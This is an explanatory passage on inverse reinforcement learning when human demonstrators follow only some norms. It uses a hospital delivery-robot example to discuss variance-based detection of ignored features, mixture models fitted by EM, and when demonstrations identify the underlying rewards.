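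In the hospital, the learner can calculate the reference distributions directly. Suppose that on ten trips Ruth keeps quiet every time and gives way three times. The variance for giving way has a probability of 0.9% if she attends to the norm and 27% if she does not. For keeping quiet, the probabilities are 62% and 4%. If the four possible subsets were equally likely initially, there is now a 90% chance that she neglected only giving way. But "neglected" here covers both indifference and inattention, since they predict the same variance.

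### Tests on a simulated robot arm

The main experiments simulated the coffee-carrying task. Four features mattered: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. A simulated person gave 10 initial demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more while attending only to the features the robot asked about. The researchers then used the true reward to score the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

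For comparison, one robot asked about features chosen at random for each new demonstration, and another picked random features at the start and kept asking about those. An "oracle" robot was told which features the person had ignored.

When the person had ignored one feature, the variance method beat both random strategies regardless of which feature it was, and came close to the oracle. When the ignored feature was the laptop, the other person at the table or the angle of the cup, the robot improved faster and ended with a better reward. With two ignored features, the method kept its advantage for all six pairs, though the size of the advantage varied. The researchers also added four objects that did not matter (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) and had the language model GPT-5.2 remove irrelevant features first. The method then did at least as well as the random strategies in every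 case.

Table height was an exception to the pattern. When the simulated person ignored it, the trajectories the robot chose scored highly even before the robot had asked for anything. Merker and colleagues explain that a demonstrator who attends to the other three features can happen to do well on the fourth. So a high variance doesn't show how much harm ignoring a feature would do.

These results show that the diagnosis is good enough to guide questions in a favourable setting. The simulated person resembled the simulated demonstrators used to produce the reference distributions, because both either attended to a feature strongly or ignored it. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real people may pay less attention to a feature without ignoring it completely, and that their attention may shift during a demonstration.

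The detector also raises false alarms. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe cases where it flagged features the demonstrator had attended to. Their newer method discards what the robot learned from the demonstrations about a flagged feature, so a false alarm resets a useful weight to zero until the robot relearns it from the person's answers to further questions.

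### When variance misleads

High variance is a good sign that a feature was ignored only if ignored features vary more. For norms, this depends on how much a person gives up to follow the norm. The table compares someone who values a norm at 4 with someone who ignores it.

| Cost of complying | Follower complies | Variance | Non-follower complies | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 27% | 0.20 |
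| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |

When complying carries a penalty of 2, as it might in a narrow corridor, the follower complies 88% of the time and the other person 12%, so their variances are equal. When the penalty is 3, the follower varies more. Reference distributions that include the right penalty would correct for this reversal, but they can't separate two equal variances. A learner that also used average compliance could easily tell the two people apart. The variance method works on the robot arm because nothing pushes a neglected feature firmly in one direction.

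Variance is also low when people have few chances to break a norm. Suppose Ruth meets a patient on only one trip in twenty and, as before, fails to give way 73% of the time. She then breaks the norm on under 4% of trips, with a variance of 0.035, which is lower than her variance for keeping quiet (0.045), a norm she cares about. If the reference distributions come from busier corridors, the learner will infer that she attends to patients' right of way and will never query it. If they come from equally empty corridors, both distributions will be close to zero and the test will provide little evidence either way.

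This is a problem for the method, because Merker and colleagues list poor coverage as one reason demonstrations fail to convey a feature, and they mention features that stay constant. A constant feature has no variance, so a detector that looks for high variance will miss it. The natural fix is to count only the trips on which the norm applied. Ruth's variance for giving way is then 0.197 again, but the hospital needs twenty times as many trips to get the same number of useful ones, and the learner has to know when the norm applies.

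The opposite mistake occurs when the demonstrators differ. If the learner pools Ruth's and Omar's trips, compliance with each norm is 61% and the variance is 0.238. That is higher than the variance for a porter who ignores the norm entirely (0.197) and close to the maximum of 0.25. About half of it comes from the difference between the two porters, and the rest is the average variance within each porter's trips. The detector would flag both norms as neglected, though each has a porter who follows it on 95% of trips. If the learner then gave both norms an attention weight near zero, it would discard its best evidence about their value.

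If the trips are labelled by person, the learner can easily solve the problem by calculating each person's variance separately. Without labels, it would first have to sort the trips by the norms they follow.

### Who decides that a norm matters?

Even when the variance test works perfectly, it doesn't separate the norms Ruth ignored from those she doesn't care about. In the robot-arm experiments, the researchers used GPT-5.2, a language model, to make this distinction. They gave it a description of the task and asked, for each feature, whether a typical human would consider it necessary. They instructed it to answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and no if this was unclear. The robot then dropped every feature that got a no.

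After Ruth's twenty trips, there was a 60% chance that giving way was worthless to her and a 40% chance that she merely ignored the norm. Suppose the language model outputs "yes" for 90% of norms that matter and 20% of norms that don't. A "yes" raises the chance that Ruth merely ignored the norm to 75%, and a "no" lowers it to 8%. With the same twenty trips as evidence, the hospital's robot would therefore give way after a "yes" but not after a "no".

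Merker and colleagues' newer method softens this slightly by asking the language model about each feature ten times. If most answers are "irrelevant", the robot assumes that the feature's weight is near zero, and the larger the majority, the more firmly it assumes this. Otherwise, it treats a high-variance feature as unknown and asks about it. So for a high-variance norm, a single answer can determine whether the robot asks about the norm or assumes that it hardly matters.

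Using a language model is sensible in the cases the researchers tested, because most people would agree that a robot carrying hot coffee should keep away from a person and need not keep away from an apple. The experiments don't show how well this works for norms that are local or disputed. For example, a ward might leave the left side of its corridor free for patients who are learning to walk again. A model prompted about typical humans may not identify this norm as important, and its prompt tells it to answer no when the case is unclear. Such conventions are seldom written down, so they are also the ones a hospital most needs the robot to learn from people.

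Asking about a typical human can still be useful, though, because the hospital may want the robot to give way even if Ruth truly doesn't care. In that case, the language model's answer may be closer to what the hospital needs than a perfect reading of Ruth's preferences would be. But the answer is evidence from outside the demonstrations, so if it is wrong, more trips by Ruth will not correct it.

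### A norm that is not on the list

So far the learner has had a feature for every norm and only needed to find the weights. Rawat and Rust observe that, in practice, the features inevitably miss some of what the demonstrator cared about. A robot without a feature for patients' right of way can't tell whether Ruth ignored it.

A learner can sometimes notice that it has no feature for something people want, because their behaviour stops making sense. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed an early version of this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates a single rationality parameter β, the inverse of the temperature, along with the reward weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the demonstrator looks close to random under all of them, which suggests that they want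 something the robot has no feature for. They call the estimated β the robot's situational confidence. When it is zero, all the weights explain the behaviour equally well, so the robot keeps its previous beliefs instead of learning something false.

Doubling all the reward weights and halving β leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so the overall size of the weights was fixed to make values of β comparable. This would not be enough for the model with separate attention weights, because each feature has its own scale.

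Suppose the hospital's robot knows that stopping lowers a porter's reward by 1 but has no feature for patients. Under its model, a porter stops with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is never more than half. Omar stops on 95% of the occasions when a patient is near. The robot's best fit is β = 0, which treats him as flipping a coin. The gap between 50% and 95% is a clear sign that the model is missing something.

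Ruth stops on 27% of those occasions, which β = 1 fits exactly. Her behaviour doesn't look odd, because she ignores the missing norm. A learner can detect a missing norm only from someone who follows it, and pooling the demonstrators hides even that evidence. If one person in five follows the norm, the best-fitting β is 0.38, and if one in ten does, it is 0.68. The learner could mistake either group for people who are a little erratic.

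Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine levels of β. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's features captured, its confidence was low for every combination.

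In a separate experiment, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When the correction concerned an unknown feature, a robot that learned less from pushes it couldn't explain ended up closer to the behaviour people wanted. There was no significant difference when the feature was known.

The method failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also kept well away from the laptop, and from such a demonstration the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Similarly, if patients mostly come out of ward doors, the hospital's robot might learn from Omar to stop at ward doors, and then fail to stop for a patient elsewhere. More varied demonstrations help, because a wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all. But a more flexible reward function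 makes it easier for the robot to find some explanation that fits, so it needs more demonstrations to detect that a feature is missing.

Low confidence can also have other causes. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave a better score to lowering it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot found the right weights. Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

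The recordings may also lack something the demonstrator could perceive. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can make experts in fields such as healthcare look worse than they are and mislead the learner about their rewards. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. If Omar stops because he hears a patient behind a door and the camera has no microphone, information about the patient would explain his stop without a new norm.

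The later paper *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that asks the person to teach it a new feature when its confidence falls below a threshold. The robot adds the feature to its list, then returns to the input it couldn't explain. In the hospital example, Omar's puzzling stops would lead the robot to learn a feature for patients' right of way. Ruth's trips would then show a high variance on that feature, and the robot would again be unable to tell whether she ignored the norm or didn't care about it.

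## How can unlabelled demonstrations be sorted by the norms they follow?

If the hospital's recordings don't show who made each trip, the learner can't calculate separate compliance rates for Ruth and Omar. But trips that keep both norms are rarer than a single reward function predicts, which suggests that more than one kind of person made them. A mixture model uses such patterns to estimate what each kind of person values and how many of the trips each kind made.

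### One reward function per hidden type

The model assumes that there are J hidden types of demonstrator. Type j has its own reward weights θⱼ and produces a share ρⱼ of the demonstrations, called its mixing proportion. The probability of a trajectory is then

P(τ) = ρ₁P(τ | θ₁) + … + ρ_J P(τ | θ_J)

where each P(τ | θⱼ) is the maximum entropy formula with that type's weights. If the learner knew which type produced each trip, it could fit each type's weights by ordinary IRL. If it knew the weights, it could work out which type probably produced each trip. Since it knows neither, it starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations. This procedure is called expectation-maximization (EM).

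In the expectation step, the learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability uᵢⱼ that trip i came from type j:

uᵢⱼ = ρⱼP(τᵢ | θⱼ) / [ρ₁P(τᵢ | θ₁) + … + ρ_J P(τᵢ | θ_J)]

In the maximization step, it updates the mixing proportions and the weights, using all N trips:

ρⱼ = (u₁ⱼ + … + u_Nⱼ) / N

θⱼ = the θ that maximizes u₁ⱼ ln P(τ₁ | θ) + … + u_Nⱼ ln P(τ_N | θ)

The last line is maximum entropy IRL with each trip counted in proportion to the probability that it belongs to the type. A trip that almost certainly came from Omar's type hardly affects the weights of Ruth's. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, derive both steps and show that one small improvement to the weights in each round is enough to keep improving the overall fit. This saves a lot of computation because the learner needn't solve each IRL problem completely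 every round.

### One round in the hospital

Suppose the learner currently estimates that there are two equally common types. Type 1 values quiet at 4 and giving way at 0, and type 2 values quiet at 0 and giving way at 4. The expectation step gives these results.

| Kind of trip | Share of all trips | Probability if type 1 | Probability if type 2 | Chance it came from type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
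| Keeps quiet only | 35.5% | 69.6% | 1.3% | 0.98 |
| Gives way only | 35.5% | 1.3% | 69.6% | 0.02 |
| Does both | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 0.50 |
| Does neither | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.50 |

In the maximization step, type 1's compliance with quiet is (0.98 × 35.5 + 0.50 × 25.6) / 50, or 95%, and with giving way is (0.02 × 35.5 + 0.50 × 25.6) / 50, or 27%. These rates correspond to values of 4 and 0, so the estimates don't change and the procedure has finished. It doesn't identify who made the trips that kept both norms, but splitting them evenly gives the right averages.

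A real learner would start from a worse guess. Suppose it first assumes that type 1 values quiet at 2 and giving way at 1, and that type 2 values quiet at 1 and giving way at 2.

| Round | Type 1's value for quiet | Type 1's value for giving way | Chance that a quiet-only trip is type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
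| 10 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Pooling the same trips gave each norm a value of 1.45. The mixture recovers the value of 4 without labels, but not from every starting point. If both types start with identical weights, each trip is equally likely to belong to either type. Both types then fit all the trips equally and stay at 1.45.

Demonstrations are also easier to sort when each one contains more behaviour. About 29% of single trips fit both types equally well, but if the recordings came in batches of five trips by the same unnamed porter, only about 0.2% of batches would consist entirely of such trips.

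### How many types are there?

In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) credit Babeş-Vroman and colleagues with first applying EM to this problem, in 2011. The 2011 method could learn several reward functions from unlabelled demonstrations, but the user had to choose how many.

EM can fail even with the right number of types. Rajasekaran and colleagues simulated 25 trips by an aggressive driver, who cut in front of other cars, and 25 by an evasive one, who kept away from them. A single reward function produced driving that was neither aggressive nor evasive. EM with two types often did no better, because it put all the trips into one type and learned the same compromise.

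Choi and Kim removed the need to fix the number in 2012, with a model based on the Dirichlet process. It allows for any number of types but favours a few large ones. One way to describe it is the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new diner usually joins a busy table but occasionally starts a new one. If Nⱼ of the other N − 1 demonstrations currently belong to type j, the prior probabilities for the remaining one are

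- Nⱼ / (N − 1 + α) for joining type j
- α / (N − 1 + α) for starting a new type

The learner multiplies each type's prior probability by the probability of the trip under that type's reward. With 100 trips and α = 1, the prior probability of a new type is 1%. A trip that fits a new type fifty times better than the existing ones would still have only about a one-in-three chance of starting it. The learner could therefore easily miss a norm that somebody followed on only one recorded trip.

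Rajasekaran and colleagues combined this prior with EM and compared the result with Choi and Kim's method. On a small grid with three reward functions and one demonstration of each, their version took an average of 7 rounds to find the right number of types, while Choi and Kim's took 13. With the two driving styles, it started with many types and reached the correct two in under 20 rounds.

In a more realistic driving simulator, the method sorted 50 demonstrations into five types, where the researchers had expected two. The types contained 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The two largest matched the intended styles, and the researchers attribute the others to inconsistencies in how they had generated the driving. That explanation is plausible because they created the data themselves. In a hospital, the size of a five-trip type wouldn't show whether it came from an erratic porter or from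 the only person who follows an important norm.

The user still has to choose α, which affects how readily new types appear. Rajasekaran and colleagues got similar results with values from 3 to 10. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) got the best results with values between 0.5 and 1. Higher values produced too many types, and lower values too few.

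Bighashdel and colleagues mainly addressed another limitation of earlier methods, which represented rewards as weighted sums of given features. They used a neural network with a base shared by all types and a separate output for each, so the types share a way of describing situations but can have different values. In simulated grids where the reward depended on combinations of nearby objects, the method recovered three reward functions more accurately than the 2011 and 2012 methods. The researchers then varied the true number of reward functions from one to six, with 16 demonstrations of each. Versions of the method fixed at two or five types did worse when that number was wrong, while versions that inferred the number were less affected by changes in the true number.

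A simpler approach is to fit models with different numbers of types and compare them by a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), m ln N − 2 ln L, where m is the number of fitted quantities, N is the number of observations and L is the likelihood of the data. Lower scores are better, so an extra type has to improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for its extra weights. In the hospital, a model with one type has two weights, and a model with two types has four weights and a mixing proportion. The two-type model scores better once there are about 40 trips.

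### Good fits with the wrong rewards

BIC relies on the likelihood, which can be a poor guide to whether the rewards are right. Snoswell and colleagues showed this with simulated travellers who each preferred one of three kinds of terrain. They ran EM on 100 unlabelled demonstrations and repeated the experiment on 100 random maps. In one version, EM started from random weights. In another, the learner first used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group demonstrations with similar features, then started EM from rewards fitted to each group.

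| Starting point | Rounds of EM | Negative log-likelihood | Sorting error (0 to 1) | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Clusters of similar demonstrations | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels, without EM | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The random start had nearly twice the reward error of the clustered start but fitted the data almost as well, so a user comparing only their likelihoods would have had little reason to prefer the clustered start. With clustering, the learner did about as well as one that had the true labels.

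Snoswell and colleagues prove that a start of this kind is close to a point where EM settles if the types are sufficiently distinct in their features. Single trips in the hospital are not distinct enough, so k-means would divide them by one norm alone, for example into trips where the porter kept quiet and trips where the porter didn't. EM would then keep this split, because the resulting pair of types fits the four kinds of trip exactly as well as the true pair. One type would appear to value giving way at 0.67 and the other at 3.33. Clustering batches of trips by the same porter would avoid this mistake, since the averages for Ruth's batches and Omar's would form two separate clusters.

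On real GPS records of taxis in Porto, the researchers estimated that there were about three types. The different starting points led to similar fits and largely similar rewards. About 85–90% of drivers seemed to share a preference for faster roads, and the rest differed in the areas and kinds of road they preferred. These descriptions are sensible, but the experiment can't show whether they are correct because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards.

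### People who switch in the middle of a demonstration

So far each demonstration has belonged to a single type. But Ruth might concentrate on keeping quiet near the wards and start watching for patients once she reaches the main corridor. Her trip would either fit neither type well or seem to come from a third type who cares moderately about both norms.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) lets the hidden type change from one action to the next. The model has a probability for each possible switch, for example a 5% chance per action of moving from type 1 to type 2. The expectation step now calculates the probability of each type at every moment of the demonstration, using what came before and after. The maximization step updates the switching probabilities as well as the rewards.

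The researchers applied this to mice exploring a maze, represented as 127 locations, with a single source of water. They used 200 trajectories from mice that had been short of water, and two types gave the best BIC score. Under the type they called "thirsty", the mice headed straight for the water, and under "tired" they returned to the entrance and stayed there. The thirsty phase usually came first, and mice rarely went back to it after switching. The model predicted unseen trajectories better than an earlier method in which the reward changes gradually.

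The number of types was less clear in another experiment, where nine mice had to work out which of two spouts gave water. Two or three types seemed reasonable by BIC, and the researchers chose three partly because the result was easier to interpret biologically. That is legitimate for describing behaviour, but it means the number of types partly reflects what the analyst finds meaningful.

For partial demonstrations, a switching model can use evidence that an ordinary mixture model would miss. If Ruth reliably gives way for half of each trip, she evidently cares about the norm, and her lapses in the other half seem more likely to come from inattention or circumstances. If she never gives way, a switching model can't explain the omission any better than an ordinary one.

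### Recent use with students and patients

Much of the evidence above comes from simulations, but Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied a mixture method developed in 2023 to the decisions of real students using a program that teaches probability. Before each problem, the students chose whether to solve it alone, solve it together with the program or see a worked solution. Of the 128 students, 53 had moved up to a higher performance group by the final test or stayed in the top one, and Islam treated their choices as good demonstrations.

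The mixture predicted 79.5% of choices in held-out data, against 73.7% for the same method with a single reward function. It also did better in a harder test, where it learned from 24 students in one year and predicted the choices of 29 students in the next (74.5% against 66.9%). The first analysis produced four types, containing 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. Students of different types did not differ significantly in how much they had learned, so the types seem to be different ways of studying well.

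The benefit was less consistent in hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock. On one of three datasets, the mixture beat the single-reward method on every measure, but on the other two, each method did better on some measures. Islam added types until one was empty or the fit stopped improving noticeably. The true rewards were unknown, so Islam judged the models by how well they predicted decisions. The results are good evidence that people differ in ways a single reward doesn't capture, but weaker evidence that the four types correspond to four real sets of values.

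### A shared reward with personal differences

Another approach assumes that all demonstrators share part of their reward, and adds a separate part for each individual or style. Most versions need labels, so they are an option for a hospital that knows who made each trip.

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, used this to separate a task from the strategies people use for it. Tennis players all want to win the point, for example, but some rush to the net and others stay back. The reward for strategy i is

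Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ

where R₀ is the shared task reward, Sᵢ is the reward specific to the strategy, and αᵢ sets its importance. A penalty on the size of Sᵢ encourages the learner to put as much as possible into R₀.

In a simulation, 20 strategies balanced a pole on a cart while leaning it at different angles. The learned task reward correlated at 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that fitted a single reward to all the strategies. For a simulated one-legged robot that could either hop or crawl, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89, respectively, for the two methods. The method that learned the task reward separately relies on every demonstrator doing nearly as well as possible at the shared task, whatever their style.

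Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, instead treat what is personal to each demonstrator as error. Demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward and εᵢ is a personal bias, and a precision βᵢ sets how consistently they choose. The researchers simulated five flawed demonstrators at a time on a grid, in 121 combinations of bias and precision. The policy learned this way did 30.3% better on average than one from ordinary maximum entropy IRL. However, they drew the biases at random around zero, so errors in opposite directions tended to offset each other.

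When every demonstrator omits most of the norms, the omissions all skew the behaviour in the same direction, and the data alone don't show which part of the behaviour is shared. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that their model could fit the demonstrations with a shared reward of zero and a different bias for each person. To discourage this, they penalise the squared size of the biases.

In the hospital example, the result depends on how strongly biases are penalized. Suppose there are as many demonstrators as norms, each follows a different one, and everyone's precision is 1. With a weak penalty, the learner can fit each person's values exactly, and the smallest biases come from setting each shared weight to the average across people. A very strong penalty removes the biases, which is the same as pooling.

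| Norms and demonstrators | Shared value of each norm, weak penalty | Shared value of each norm, very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With five norms and a weak penalty, giving way has a weight of 0.80 in the shared reward. This is less than the reward lost by complying, so a robot that maximized the shared reward would never give way. The remaining 3.20 of Omar's 4 becomes his personal bias, as if giving way to patients were his own unusual preference. The other four porters, who don't give way, each get a small bias of −0.80. Penalizing the absolute size of the biases instead of their squares would be worse, because it would set each shared weight to the median across demonstrators, which is zero when there are three or more.

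The task-and-strategy version has a similar problem. All the porters deliver trays well, so it would treat delivery as the shared task, and being quiet and giving way as matters of style. This is sensible for table tennis, where the robot can pick any stroke that returns the ball, but bad for learning norms, because the hospital wants the robot to follow both.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes an even stronger assumption, that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in proportions that depend on skill. With Ruth and Omar as the only demonstrators, this model can fit the trips perfectly by treating one porter's behaviour as good and the other's as bad. An expert then answers a few questions to establish which is which, but neither labelling would be right.

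The models could avoid diluting the norms by letting personal differences lower a norm's value but never raise it. Omar's trips would then require a shared value of at least 4 for giving way, and Ruth's behaviour would count as a shortfall. But this assumes that Ruth has overlooked a norm she ought to follow. If the hospital doesn't want the norm and Omar has just picked up a habit, the models would impose his habit on everyone.

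### What a type's zero means

A mixture model avoids this dilution by letting each type keep its own values. But when a type's value for a norm is zero, like Ruth's, it describes the type's behaviour rather than how much the norm matters. The tired mice's reward, for example, leads them away from the water even though mice need to drink.

The mixing proportions don't measure how important each norm is either, because they depend on whose trips the hospital recorded. If Ruth made nine trips for every one of Omar's, his type's share would fall to 10%, even though patients would need the right of way as much as before. A learner that averaged the two types, weighted by their shares, would assign giving way a value of 0.4 and stop doing it.

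Each type is an adherence profile rather than a single norm, and five norms allow up to 32 such profiles. If the same people always follow two norms together, both will appear in one type. To find out whether anyone upholds a norm, the hospital has to check whether it has a high weight in any type. If its weight is near zero in every type, no sizeable group in the recordings followed it, but the hospital may still need the robot to do so.

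## When do the demonstrations determine the norms?

EM finds weights that fit the recordings well, but other weights may fit equally well and imply different norms. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order in which the types are listed. If the norms aren't identifiable from the hospital's recordings, more recordings of the same kind won't determine them, and the hospital needs a different kind of evidence.

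### Many rewards behind one person's behaviour

Even a learner that knows exactly how Omar behaves can't fully determine his reward. In a wide corridor, he stops whenever a patient approaches, and this always lets the patient pass. He may value stopping itself, or he may value the patient getting past a moment later. Both rewards predict the same actions there, as long as the later one is made slightly larger to offset any discounting. But in a narrow corridor a stopped trolley blocks the way, so a robot that values stopping would stand in the patient's path instead of backing up to let them through.

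Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier result that shows how much freedom there is. If a Boltzmann-rational person takes later consequences into account, every reward function that explains their behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, λ is the temperature, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The function v gives each situation a number, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the situations that could come next. The learner can choose v freely, so one person's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each situation.

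Watching people in different environments can remove most of this freedom. If two experts share a reward but work in different corridors, each has their own unknown v, and the formula must give the same reward for both in every situation and for every action. These requirements form a system of linear equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the system determines the reward up to an added constant exactly when its matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of situations. The matrix depends only on the environments and the discount factors, so a learner that knows these can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations. In some cases, two experts in the same environment are enough if one is more patient than the other. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknowns.

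No number of experts is enough to fully determine the norms if the situation includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the hour of the night. A bonus for everything done at 3 a.m. affects nobody's choices, so no behaviour can reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless for the hospital, since the bonus wouldn't affect the robot's choices either.

The theorem assumes that the experts share one reward, but partial demonstrators don't. If the hospital recorded Ruth in the wide corridor and Omar in the narrow one, a learner that combined their equations would be solving for a shared reward that doesn't exist. It would need labelled recordings of each porter in both corridors to work out their rewards separately. The four-number hospital avoids the problem because decisions there have no later consequences and the learner knows how much a porter gives up by complying. A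 porter's rate of compliance with a norm then determines how much that porter values it.

### Many mixtures behind the same trips

Removing the labels adds another ambiguity. The hospital's trips come in four kinds whose shares add up to 100%, so even unlimited recordings of single trips give the learner only three independent numbers. A mixture of two types has five unknowns (two values for each type and a mixing proportion), so many mixtures fit the trips exactly. These include the true mixture and the split by quiet that EM can reach when it starts from k-means.

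| Mixture | Type | Share of trips | Keeps quiet | Gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Ruth | 50% | 95% | 27% |
| True | Omar | 50% | 27% | 95% |
| Alternative | A | 61% | 100% | 42% |
| Alternative | B | 39% | 0% | 91% |

The ambiguity disappears if the recordings come in pairs of trips by the same unnamed porter. Under the alternative mixture, every porter is either always quiet or never quiet, so no pair would contain one quiet trip and one noisy one, but under the true mixture 24% of pairs would. If there are two types of porter and they differ on both norms, only the true mixture fits an unlimited number of pairs.

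Zhu and colleagues prove a more general result for TRAIL-IRL, their model in which people can differ in both reward and temperature. It has J rewards and H temperatures, and each person keeps one reward and one temperature throughout a trajectory. Unlimited trajectories then determine the rewards, the temperatures, how many there are of each, and the share of people with each combination, provided that

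- the learner knows the environment, the discount factor and the features
- people can get from any situation to any other
- each reward averages zero across the actions available in a situation, and all the rewards have the same overall size
- the rewards all differ, the temperatures all differ, and at least some people have each combination
- each trajectory contains at least 2R|S| − 1 actions, where R is the largest number of combinations the learner considers.

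The proof starts with infinitely long trajectories. As a trajectory gets longer, the frequencies of the demonstrator's actions approach values that only their reward and temperature could produce, so demonstrators of different types separate into groups. An algebraic argument then shows that two mixtures that agree on all trajectories of the stated length must also agree on longer ones.

Requiring rewards to average zero removes the freedom to choose v, but only by convention. Among all the rewards that explain a person's behaviour, the learner returns the one that averages zero, which may not be the person's actual reward. For Omar, the learned reward could still give the stop some of the value that belongs to the patient getting past. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learned norm will carry over to a new corridor.

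### Careless followers and other objectives

A learner that assumes everyone is equally consistent can mistake carelessness for different values. For example, if Ruth's temperature were 3, a learner that assumes a temperature of 1 would infer that she values quiet at 2 and giving way at 0.67. It would underestimate how much she values quiet and infer that she cares somewhat about patients' right of way, although she doesn't.

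Observing more ordinary trips would never expose the mistake, because both descriptions predict the same rates. Their predictions differ when complying becomes easier or harder, as it might in a narrow corridor.

| Description | Quiet, cost 1 | Giving way, cost 1 | Quiet, cost 2 | Giving way, cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values 4 and 0, temperature 3 | 73% | 42% | 66% | 34% |
| Values 2 and 0.67, temperature 1 | 73% | 42% | 50% | 21% |

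A careless person responds less to the extra cost, so a hospital that recorded trips in both corridors could tell the two descriptions apart.

Zhu and colleagues instead separate carelessness from values by giving all rewards the same size. They prove that, for trajectories of the required length, no single-temperature mixture can match the data from a mixture with several temperatures and the same number of components.

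Their smallest example has three options and people who each choose three times. The first option is the favourite of 90% of people, and the second is the favourite of the other 10%. Half of each group are careful and pick their favourite 98% of the time, while the other half are careless and pick it 40% of the time. The chance that someone picks the first option all three times is 45.4%, and the chance that they pick the first, second and third options in that order is 1.8%. Four rewards with a shared temperature can't produce both figures. If the temperature is high, the first figure is at most 42.2%, and if it is low, the second stays below 1.64%. These differences are small, so a learner would need a lot of data to detect them.

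The result depends on the rewards having the same size, because smaller rewards have the same effect as a higher temperature. So in this model, the difference between being careless and caring less about everything is partly a matter of definition. This is less of a problem when the goal is mainly to identify which norms someone follows than when it is to estimate how much each norm is worth.

### Tests with simulated travellers and storks

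Zhu and colleagues tested their method on simulated travellers moving towards different targets on a grid of 80 squares. When they gave the model the right numbers of rewards and temperatures, longer trajectories improved both the estimated rewards and the sorting of travellers into types. With only ten actions per trajectory, more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting. This makes sense because extra travellers help to show which types exist, but the learner still has only ten actions from which to classify each traveller.

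The researchers then compared the method with single-temperature mixtures with the same number of components. They used 300 trajectories of 500 or 1,000 actions, with four combinations of rewards and temperatures. The method with several temperatures predicted new trajectories better in every setting. Its median advantage per action was tiny but accumulated over a trajectory. In the simplest setting, it made a typical trajectory of 1,000 actions nearly nine times as likely.

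BIC selected the right numbers of both rewards and temperatures in 90–100% of runs, depending on the setting. Each trajectory had 1,000 actions, whereas the theorem requires 2,559 for the range of models considered, so its condition seems stricter than necessary. But unlike real porters, the simulated travellers behaved exactly as the model assumes.

The researchers also applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. The model with the best BIC score had four rewards and three temperatures. The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse, which is strong evidence that the storks differed in more ways than a few single-temperature rewards can capture. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a type that flew south-west, and older birds to one that stayed in the north.

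These data are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With 7,893 map squares and 12 combinations, the theorem would require 189,431 moves per trajectory, while the storks averaged about 74. Three of the 12 combinations also contained almost no birds. The four rewards may still be a good description, but the theorem doesn't show that this description is the only one.

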